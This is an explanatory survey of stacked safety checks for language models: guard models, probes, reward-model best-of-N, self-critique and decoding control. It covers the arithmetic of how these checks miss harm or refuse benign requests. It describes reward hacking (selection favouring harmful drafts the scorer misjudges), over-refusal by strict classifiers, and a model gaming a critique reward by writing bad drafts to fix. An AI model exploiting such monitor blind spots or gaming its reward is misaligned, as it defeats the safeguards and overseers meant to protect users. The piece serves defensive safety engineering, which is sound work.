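# Stacking safety checks in language model generation: reward models, self-critique and decoding control

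## What the checks are and how they are put together

A safety check on a language model is any component that scores, blocks, revises or steers the model's text to keep harmful material from reaching the user. A stack is two or more checks that act on the same generation. Large developers now routinely run stacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the model's own trained refusals, safety classifiers around the model, and detection of misuse after it happens. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) justifies a similar arrangement for Claude Fable 5 on the grounds that each mechanism is imperfect alone but the combination makes the model very difficult to misuse. How much a stack improves on its best single check depends on what each check does and how the developer combines them.

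Safety engineers call this approach defence in depth. *Defense in Depth* (NRC, 2016), a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the name to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug trench lines far behind the front so that an enemy who broke through one line would meet another. The people in charge of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language for their own "lines of defense", which included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a backup to the backup shutdown system. A 1957 report by the US Atomic Energy Commission, quoted in NRC (2016), held that the destruction of a reactor core would endanger the public only if two additional lines of defence also failed. The term "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear engineering at Hanford in 1958, and the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg,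 applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress. James Reason later gave the idea its best-known image, a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

### How a model writes, and where a check can act

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The prompt is the user's message plus any instructions the developer has placed before it. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Barolo's example, if the text so far is "The study found that", the model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The software then samples a token, meaning that it draws one at random according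 to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the step as a formula. If zᵢ is the raw score, or logit, that the model computes for token i, the probability of that token is

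pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ, the temperature, is a positive number that the user or developer chooses. A low temperature favours the likeliest tokens and a high one evens out the chances. In Barolo's example "participants" is 1.33 times as likely as "women" at τ = 1. The ratio rises to 1.78 at τ = 0.5 and falls to about 1.15 at τ = 2.

Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Each token also becomes input for the tokens after it, so a small change early in a response can alter everything that follows. Several of the checks below make use of one or the other of these facts.

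A check can act on the prompt before the model writes anything, on the model's reasoning, on each token as the model produces it, or on the finished draft. Reasoning models can produce a long chain of thought before they respond, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains, and a check can inspect that text too. A check that waits for the draft has more information to use. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a case in which a classifier passes a prompt as safe, then correctly flags it once it also has the model's response to read. But if an early check blocks the prompt, the model doesn't have to generate anything.

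### The five checks

A reward model gives a response a numerical score for how good or safe it is. Developers typically train it on human judgements of model outputs. The simplest way to use one during generation is best-of-N, where the system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes systems that keep a separate cost model for harm, so that a response's helpfulness cannot offset its harm within a single score.

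In self-critique, the generating model reviews its own draft and uses the review to revise it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a reduced form without the revision. The model re-reads its output in a new context that contains only that text and an instruction to look for harm. If it finds any, a refusal replaces the draft.

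Decoding control means changing, rejecting or rewinding tokens during generation. Some methods adjust the probabilities just before the model samples each token. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Other methods discard recent tokens and resume from an earlier point. *CARE* (2025) does this with a buffer that makes recent tokens easy to take back.

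A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. How well it works depends partly on the text it receives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a pair of guard models, one for prompts and one for responses, with a single guard model that classifies each response together with its prompt. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the pair, and 2 in 226,000 against the single model. The rate per query was roughly half as high for the single model, but with only two vulnerabilities found, chance could account for much of the difference.

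A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the generating model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over a window of neighbouring tokens during training, so that one stray value does not cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

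These components produce three kinds of result. A guard model or a probe gives a verdict, which can block a response. Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring draft, even when every draft is harmful, unless the developer adds a minimum score. Self-critique and decoding control change the text itself. A developer who wants to combine all five must therefore decide what to do after each result as well as which checks to run.

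### One request, five checks

Suppose a user writes, "Which cleaning products make a dangerous gas if you mix them?" Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, though a few might not. The figures and drafts in this example are invented, but the sequence is typical.

The guard model reads the prompt first and estimates the probability of harm at 0.3. The request goes through if the developer has set the blocking threshold at 0.5, but the user gets a refusal if the threshold is 0.2. If the request goes through, the probe computes a score at each token as the model writes its answer. The score rises when the text names particular products, then settles below the probe's own threshold.

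Partway through a draft, one continuation shifts from which products to keep apart to how to produce more of the gas. Decoding control rejects it, returns to the end of the previous sentence and samples again. The system repeats this process until it has four complete drafts. One is a refusal, one is only a list of products, one is a list with advice on ventilation, and the last digresses into the history of bleach. The reward model scores the list with advice highest. In the self-critique step, the model reviews that draft, finds that it omits what to do after accidental exposure, and adds a line about leaving the room and calling a poison centre.

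The user gets a better answer than the first draft. But at two points a slightly stricter setting would have produced no answer, and a user with bad intentions would have received the same text as a worried parent.

### Misses and false refusals

The miss rate of a check is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. Its false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that go unanswered because of it. The two rates have different denominators, and harmless requests normally far outnumber harmful ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a check that misses 10% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones lets 10 harmful requests through and leaves about 10,000 harmless ones unanswered.

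Most checks produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold at which the score triggers a block. A stricter threshold reduces misses but adds false refusals. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably benign. It calls this zone the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In the week of the launch in June 2026, a writer for Understanding AI typed "What is protein?" and the system handed the question to a less capable model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). This is milder than a refusal, but it is still a false positive.

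Better training can improve a classifier's trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful requests, whereas changing its threshold only reduces one at the expense of the other. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology-related handovers to the weaker model fell by about 85% in testing, and the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research questions.

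### Veto stacks and cascades

In a veto stack, any one check can block, so harm gets through only if every check misses it. This is the simplest argument for stacking. If two checks each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful requests, the first lets 100 through. If the second also misses 10% of those 100, 10 get through, or 1% of the total.

Adding checks increases false refusals, because a harmless request has to pass every check. If each check wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, two independent checks block 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, and five block nearly 10%.

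A cascade runs a check that takes little compute on every case and sends only the flagged cases to a second check that takes more. The second check decides those cases, so it can clear a harmless request that the first check flagged by mistake, but it never receives a harmful request that the first check passed. The arithmetic is the same as for a veto stack, with the two kinds of error swapped. False refusal rates multiply, which makes the combined rate smaller, while misses accumulate. The table shows both arrangements for independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. In the last row, the first check is set to be more sensitive, so it misses only 1% of harmful cases but flags 10% of harmless ones.

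| Arrangement | Harmful cases that get through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 2% |
| Veto stack of two | 1% | 4% |
| Veto stack of five | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| Cascade of two | 19% | 0.04% |
| Cascade with a sensitive cheap check | 10.9% | 0.2% |

A cascade of two equal checks misses almost twice as much harm as one check alone. Making the first check more sensitive prevents most of these extra misses, and its mistaken flags only send cases to the second check. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their first classifier, which uses little compute, to flag the vast majority of the adversarial examples they had on file. This sent about 10% of all traffic to the second classifier, which uses more compute. Their final system uses a probe for the first check and combines the probe with a guard model for the second. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38%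 for the company's earlier system, which had no cascade. They had also retrained the classifiers, so the cascade accounts for only part of the drop. The cascade's larger benefit was that it reduced the amount of computation.

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) shows the veto stack's weakness in practice. Adding a commercial moderation classifier to both the prompts and the responses of a safety-trained Llama model significantly increased refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, but one family of adversarial prompts still succeeded more than half the time. The paper proposes using the classifier to trigger closer scrutiny instead of an outright block, which would turn the veto into a cascade.

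Real systems mix the two designs. Anthropic's cascade surrounds a model that is itself trained to refuse some requests, so the model can decline a request that the cascade would have allowed.

Every figure in the table depends on the checks' errors being independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same calculation for alignment techniques in general. Ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail one time in ten billion, which is far better than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. If the ten always fail in the same circumstances, their joint failure rate is one in ten, the same as using only one of them.

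With two checks, the share of harmful requests that get through depends on how the second check handles the 100 that the first one let through. Those requests are not a random sample of the thousand and may well be the most ambiguous or best disguised, so a second check that misses 10% of harmful requests overall could miss half of them. Fifty of the thousand, or 5%, would then get through, which is better than 10% but five times the figure that multiplication gives. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that proposals to combine safeguards have usually inferred independence from how different the mechanisms look. Testing independence requires running the checks on the same inputs and counting the harmful ones that they all miss.

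## Reward models: scoring several drafts and keeping the best

Best-of-N only chooses among drafts, so it helps only if the generating model sometimes writes safe answers. How much it helps then depends on how well the reward model ranks the drafts.

### Learning from comparisons

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another language model marks one response in each pair as the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formulation, which uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the probability that the labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

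P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the average of

loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen)))

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 0. The first formula gives an 88% chance of the recorded choice, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores were reversed, the chance would be 12% and the loss would be 2.13, so training would push the two scores towards the right order.

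The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding ten to every score for a prompt does not change the loss, so a score of 3 does not by itself mean "safe", and scores for different prompts may not be comparable. A developer who wants the system to refuse when every draft is bad has to calibrate a minimum score on labelled examples.

### One score or two

The simplest way to include safety is to ask labellers which response is better overall and let them weigh harm against everything else. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested how much safety affects such choices. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons between medical answers from 13 models, and also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, near the bottom of the preference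 ranking, failed 6.8% of the time. The models answered different mixes of questions, so these figures do not show which model is safer. Comparisons within pairs are better evidence, and in those, length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than harmlessness and accuracy did. A reward model trained on those choices would tend to reward the same features.

The alternative is to score harm with a separate cost model, as Dai and colleagues did in Safe RLHF (2024). The developer can then reject drafts that exceed a cost limit and rank the rest by helpfulness. However, *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that ranking drafts after a safety filter can favour unsafe drafts that the filter missed.

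*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward model designs on models that read images as well as text. A reward model with a single score matched the reference labels on 79.1% of pairs. One that scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then weighted the two scores according to the prompt, matched them on 96.3%. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra labels the second model was trained on. GPT-4o produced the labels for both training and testing, so the results show how well each design reproduces GPT-4o's judgements.

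A safety score can also rank degrees of harm. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model to order responses by how severely they break a set of guidelines. This ranking is useful in best-of-N when every draft has some fault and the system has to return the least bad one.

### Best-of-N, step by step

The system samples N drafts independently from the same prompt, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring. The generating model itself does not change.

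Suppose 30% of a model's drafts for a prompt are unsafe. With a perfect scorer, the user gets an unsafe answer only if all N drafts are unsafe. For four drafts, the chance is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

The 30% has to hold for that prompt. If half of a developer's prompts never produce an unsafe draft and the other half do so 60% of the time, the average is still 30%. But all four drafts will be unsafe for 6.5% of prompts, eight times as many as if the rate were 30% for every prompt.

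Now suppose the scorer fails to detect one unsafe draft in ten, so that 3% of all drafts are unsafe but still score well. These drafts might tie with the safe ones, in which case the system picks at random among the tied drafts. Or they might score higher than the safe ones, perhaps because a complete set of dangerous instructions looks more helpful than a cautious answer. The table shows how often the user gets an unsafe answer in each case.

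| Drafts (N) | Perfect scorer | Missed drafts tie with safe ones | Missed drafts outscore safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4.6% | 12.0% |
| 16 | under 0.001% | 4.1% | 38.6% |
| 64 | under 0.001% | 4.1% | 85.8% |

In both right-hand columns, the scorer misses 10% of unsafe drafts. If the missed drafts tie with safe ones, the chance of selecting an unsafe draft levels off at about 4% as drafts are added. If they outscore safe ones, a single missed draft will be selected, and each extra draft makes one more likely to appear. In that case three drafts is the best choice, and twelve or more is worse than taking the model's first draft.

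### How far selection moves the output

Selection makes high-scoring responses more common than they were in the original model. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how many times likelier each returned response has become. For best-of-N it satisfies

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The bound follows from the ranks of the drafts. Let u be the share of the model's possible drafts that score below a given one. For a random draft, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that for the best of N drafts, u has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. The average of log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) under that density is log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N), which is the bound. The bound is exact when no drafts tie.

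The bound is 0.64 for four drafts and 3.17 for 64. It grows slowly with the number of drafts and is the same for every reward model, good or bad. It limits how much the output changes but doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement.

A related limit, more useful for safety, is that best-of-N can make any response at most N times as likely as before. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this fact in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. If 3% of drafts are unsafe but score well, picking the best of four can raise such drafts to at most 12% of final responses. A developer who can estimate how often unsafe drafts score well can therefore limit how many are chosen by keeping N small.

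### Over-optimisation

The last column of the table shows a simple case of over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Past some N, the measured score keeps rising while the true quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the reward model is more likely to have overrated the highest-scoring draft than the others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2023, and later work has found it in many settings.

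Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 drafts per problem from a small Llama model and used a reward model to pick one. They used reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 drafts. On a harder and more varied set, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. These experiments measure correctness, not safety, and the reward model was small and several years old, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

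Training a model to maximise a reward, like keeping the highest-scoring draft, can favour responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained two chat models against Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They used a second guard model to find harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. When the reward was one minus Jev's probability, the share of such responses in the main Llama run fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. When they rounded the same probability to a yes or no, the share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Success rates for harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test, still fell in both of those runs, so a developer who looked only at HarmBench would have missed the increase.

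### Remedies

Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward for drafts that look unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and use its prediction error as the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on the school problems was 81.1% at N = 512, almost ten points higher than without it. On the harder set, accuracy with the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, while accuracy with the penalty alone stayed at 22.1%. When used for safety, the method assumes that unsafe drafts are unusual, so if a model writes them 30% of the time, the penalty may not affect them.

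Khalaf and colleagues look for the best number of drafts, N, to choose from. They prove that, under certain assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If those assumptions hold, a developer who finds a peak knows that a larger N won't improve quality further.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a sample of responses that have both a reward score and a trusted score, perhaps from a more expensive judge. If t(u) is the trusted score of a draft at rank u, average quality under best-of-N is the integral of t(u)·N·uᴺ⁻¹. HedgeTune finds the N at which its derivative is zero:

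∫₀¹ t(u)·(1 + N ln u)·uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0

Applied to the last column of the table, this gives N = 2.9, which rounds to three.

The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of drafts to one plus a random Poisson variable with mean μ. Changing μ adjusts the strength of selection smoothly. For a given average reward score, the method moves the output almost as little as any method could, with a KL gap of at most 0.007 if scores are uniformly distributed. It does not prevent over-optimisation by itself. In the paper's tests, true quality still fell once the average number of drafts grew too large, so μ needs tuning too.

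A third option, soft best-of-n, picks a draft at random, favoring those with higher scores. In a simulation with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the reward model misjudged only the top 5% of them. With around 50 or more drafts, a tuned soft version still gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

All this tuning depends on trusted scores for the drafts that the reward model rates highest. If the harm is rare, a calibration sample may contain very few examples of it.

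### When best-of-N is optimal

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the returned response is better than an ordinary draft by the true standard. Their bound on the shortfall from an ideal model has two parts. The first represents reward hacking and grows roughly as N × ε, where N is the number of drafts and ε is how often the reward model misorders two ordinary drafts. The second shrinks as N grows, because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include a good one. At the best N, no other method that only samples and scores drafts can improve on keeping the top-scoring draft by more than a logarithmic factor.

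They also propose a variant that removes reward hacking in theory. The system draws N drafts, takes the top N/M by score, and returns one of them at random. With M = 4 and 100 drafts, it picks from the top 25. The reward-hacking part of the bound now depends on M, which stays fixed, so drawing more drafts doesn't increase it.

In the table's worst case, the top quarter of a large sample would contain all the missed drafts (3% of the total) and some safe ones (22% of the total). The user would get an unsafe answer 12% of the time, however many drafts the system drew. That is far better than 85.8%, but slightly worse than plain best-of-N with three drafts. The variant stops the decline but doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and the developer still has to choose M.

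Win rate is also a weak standard for safety because a dangerous answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one. A reward model that misjudges only a few rare, very harmful responses can still have a small ε and a high win rate.

### How accurately reward models judge safety

The safety part of RewardBench 2 has 450 prompts, each with four responses, one of them correct, so random guessing would score 25%. The leading reward models and language-model judges in 2025 scored between 88% and 97% on safety, while the best score on following precise instructions was 66.3%. In each safety item, one response declines the request and three comply. A reward model that always favoured refusals would therefore do very well, so the test is of little use for detecting false refusals.

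Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the overall benchmark score and best-of-16 results on mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction-following. They did not test whether the safety score predicts safer selection.

High average accuracy can also hide fragility. *Reward Auditor* (2025) examined reward models under realistic changes to their inputs and found high risks in nearly all of them on the safety parts of two benchmarks, including RewardBench 2.

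In the most recent figures, from Lee and colleagues, Jev passed 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful (11.2%) with at least 93% confidence. It never flagged a harmless response with that much confidence. Two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 10.9% and 12.4% when the researchers set them to be unsure as often as Jev. Confident misses are especially dangerous for best-of-N because they receive scores close to those of the safest drafts.

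A stronger judge did not solve this. In an audit of responses from the end of training, people judged ten responses harmful that the reward model had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. The sample is small and the cases are borderline, as the two human annotators initially disagreed on all ten. Some of the reward model's safety errors are on cases where people disagree about what counts as harm.

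### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of thought. Developers train it on reasoning in which every step is labelled. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as code. If p is the predicted probability that a step is good, the loss is −log p for a good step and −log(1 − p) for a bad one, averaged over the steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that labelling every step costs much more than labelling answers. Most of these models judge whether a step is correct, though some, such as *AURA* (2025), also judge whether it is safe.

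To rank whole drafts, the developer has to combine the step scores. Averaging can hide a single harmful step. If 49 steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the average is still 0.97. Using the lowest score instead would expose the harmful step.

Scoring only the final answer can miss harm in the reasoning that precedes it. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) ran about 41,000 prompts through each of 15 reasoning models and had two language models rate both the reasoning and the answer for harm. Severely harmful reasoning came before an acceptable answer in 0.02% to 3.05% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, a model's reasoning covered poisons, doses and ways to avoid detection before the model refused the request. The refusal gives no protection if the user can read the reasoning or if the system passes it to other software.

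Conversely, harmless-looking reasoning led to a severely harmful answer in 0.03% to 1.69% of cases, so scoring the reasoning steps cannot replace scoring the answer.

The meaning of a reasoning step can depend on what follows it. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful reasoning traces. A sentence such as "this activity is illegal" can begin a refusal or be a token disclaimer before harmful instructions. *GPRM* (2026) therefore judges each step in light of the later ones. However, it cannot score a new step until the model has written the rest of the reasoning, which makes it slow as a guide during generation.

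Harmful content also often appears without warning. In about 70% of the HarmThoughts traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before it contained neither a safety concern nor an attempt to justify going ahead. A process reward model would often have nothing to flag until the harmful content began.

False alarms are the other difficulty. *MedPRMBench* (2026) found that one medical process reward model caught 83.8% of wrong steps but often flagged correct ones, for an overall score of only 56.1%. Such errors accumulate over a long chain. The HarmThoughts traces averaged 56 sentences. If each harmless sentence had an independent 2% chance of being flagged, a rule that rejected any draft with a flagged sentence would reject about two thirds of harmless drafts of that length.

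## Self-critique: the model reviews its own draft

Unlike best-of-N, self-critique can turn a harmful draft into a safe one if the model can detect the harm and remove it.

### Draft, critique, revise

In an invented example, a user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking all night. The model's draft suggests talking to the neighbour, keeping a record of the noise, and hiding a sleeping tablet in the dog's food. The system sends the question and draft back to the model and tells it to look for anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the draft. In its critique, the model writes that the tablet could kill the dog. The system then sends the model the question, draft and critique and asks for a new version, which keeps the first two suggestions and replaces the tablet with earplugs and a complaint to the local council.

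The loop can fail at three points. The model may not notice the problem, it may notice but revise badly, or it may rewrite a harmless draft and introduce a problem. Let h be the share of drafts that are harmful, d the share of those that the critique detects, f the share of detected ones that the revision fixes, and b the share of harmless drafts that become harmful. The share of final responses that are harmful is then

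h × (1 − d × f) + (1 − h) × b

With h = 10%, d = 60%, f = 80% and b = 0.5%, the loop reduces harmful responses from 10% to about 5.7%. If only 1% of drafts are harmful, the same loop leaves the rate at about 1%, because it introduces about as many harmful responses as it removes.

Some designs therefore revise only when necessary. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model scores its draft from 1 to 5 on each of a list of written principles, and writes a critique and a revision only if a score falls below 3. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, with principles the model already followed well, violations fell from 0.27% in the drafts to 0.20%, whereas one cycle of a longer loop adapted from an older method, Self-Refine, raised them to 0.60%. With so few violations, chance could explain the differences, but they fit the arithmetic.

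### Four forms

Revising a draft after a critique keeps its useful parts. *SafeBehavior* (2025) revises only the answers that the model can't confidently classify as safe or unsafe.

A yes-or-no self-check skips the revision and replaces a harmful answer with a fixed refusal, as in *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025). *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) describes a variant from Phute and colleagues in which a second instance of a language model checks the answer. A yes-or-no check takes less computation than a rewrite, but the refusal would remove the good advice for the user with the noisy neighbour as well as the part about the tablet.

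A model can also reason over a written safety policy before it answers, reviewing the request and its own plan, though it may not write a full draft. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine this with drafting in a method they call Answer-Then-Check. In its hidden reasoning, the model summarises the answer it would otherwise give, compares the summary with safety policies, and then either answers or refuses. This is meant to catch disguised requests that look innocent, since the answer may reveal the harm.

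In the remaining form, a different model writes the critique and the original model revises. This helps show how much the reviewer's independence matters, though it is not strictly self-critique.

### Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which uses critique and revision as a safety method. The developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and revises it. The developer then trains the model on the results.

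The critique therefore happened during training. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, point out that this does not teach the model to criticise its drafts when people use it. When *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied the method to Llama 3-8B, harmlessness rose by 40% but helpfulness fell by 9%. The small model's revisions were often too poor to serve as training data, and the paper recommends that a stronger model check them first.

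In 2024, OpenAI's deliberative alignment brought the review into everyday use by training a model to reason explicitly about the company's safety policies before each response. Answer-Then-Check takes the same approach but also has the model summarize its intended answer.

### Effects on harmful responses and false refusals

Cao and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 80,000 examples of Answer-Then-Check and tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, in its plain form and in seven adversarial forms. The table gives Llama's averages on StrongREJECT, where a separate classifier judged harm, and its false refusals on three sets of harmless prompts.

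| Llama 3.1-8B | Harmful responses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 34.7% | 6.7% |
| With a guard model on its responses | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| Trained on ordinary safe responses | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| Trained with STAIR-DPO, another reasoning method | 5.4% | 23.0% |
| Trained on Answer-Then-Check | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Answer-Then-Check with reinforcement learning | 0.4% | 3.2% |

Answer-Then-Check lowered both error rates, which a stricter threshold cannot do. Qwen showed the same pattern. The format itself seems to help, because a version trained on 63,000 examples did better than ordinary safety training on 262,000 examples from the same source. The last row is harder to interpret because that version was also rewarded for writing a safe summary in the first place, so some of the gain comes from better drafts rather than better review. Its average on tests of general ability (mathematics,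 coding and knowledge) also fell from 61.9% to 57.6%.

The same team built its own version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment and compared it with Answer-Then-Check on two of the adversarial forms. Harmful responses got through 10.0% of the time with deliberative alignment and 6.7% of the time with Answer-Then-Check. False refusal rates were similar, at 7.6% and 7.1%. OpenAI's original may perform differently.

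Prompting a model to criticise itself without training it to do so gives less reliable results. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, first disabled refusals in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so that any safety had to come from the critique. They then ran 90 HarmBench prompts through the loop. The two models built on Llama produced far less harm after revision, but Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, mostly because they did not recognise harmful drafts (a low d in the notation above). Llama 3.1's failures more often came from a low f, because it noticed the harm but only added warnings without removing the content. Some critiques even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. The study did not measure false refusals, although an early wording of the prompts had led models to rewrite harmless responses.

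Larger models follow the self-critique loop better, at least when the principles are explicit. With Reflect, violations by GPT-4.1-mini fell from 10.4% to 2.0% on one set of 500 prompts designed to provoke bad responses. On another set, violations by Claude Haiku 3.5 fell from 47.3% to 13.3%. These figures also count violations unrelated to safety, since one principle was to include a historical parallel from a non-Western context. They show that a model can often fix violations of written rules it already had when it wrote the draft.

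Training improves the critique further. The later Reflect-Reasoning work trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to draft, criticise and revise in one pass. The reward compares each revision with the model's own draft, and each draft with one from the original model. Without the second comparison, the model could earn rewards by writing bad drafts and then fixing them. On principles not in the training data, a language-model judge preferred the trained models' responses to those produced with prompted critique in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. On adversarial prompts, Bell and colleagues found no significant change in how often the models refused.

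Several narrower studies also report benefits from self-review or safety reflection. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trained a model that reads images and text to review its answers against a policy. On one adversarial set, under 40% of its first answers were safe, compared with over 90% of its revised ones. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found that asking for a safety check first cut harmful responses to below 5% in several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to pretraining data, and the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in a second variant. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that models trained to reflect wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts that look dangerous, while refusing harmful ones about as often as before.

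### Can a model see what it missed?

The main objection to self-critique is that the model reviews the draft with the same knowledge it used to write it, so it may overlook harm it missed while writing.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated two possible causes, a lack of knowledge and a failure to use it. The experiment placed an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right result. The blind spot is

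1 − (success rate on its own errors) / (success rate on the user's errors)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's correction rate when an error seems to be its own rather than the user's. A model that corrects 80% of errors that seem to be the user's and 28% of those that seem to be its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%. The tests used mathematics and logic problems, not safety cases. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models were able to correct these errors but did not do so without the added word. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, in which people rarely stop to correct themselves.

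However, those errors were planted. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore helps only a little with natural errors.

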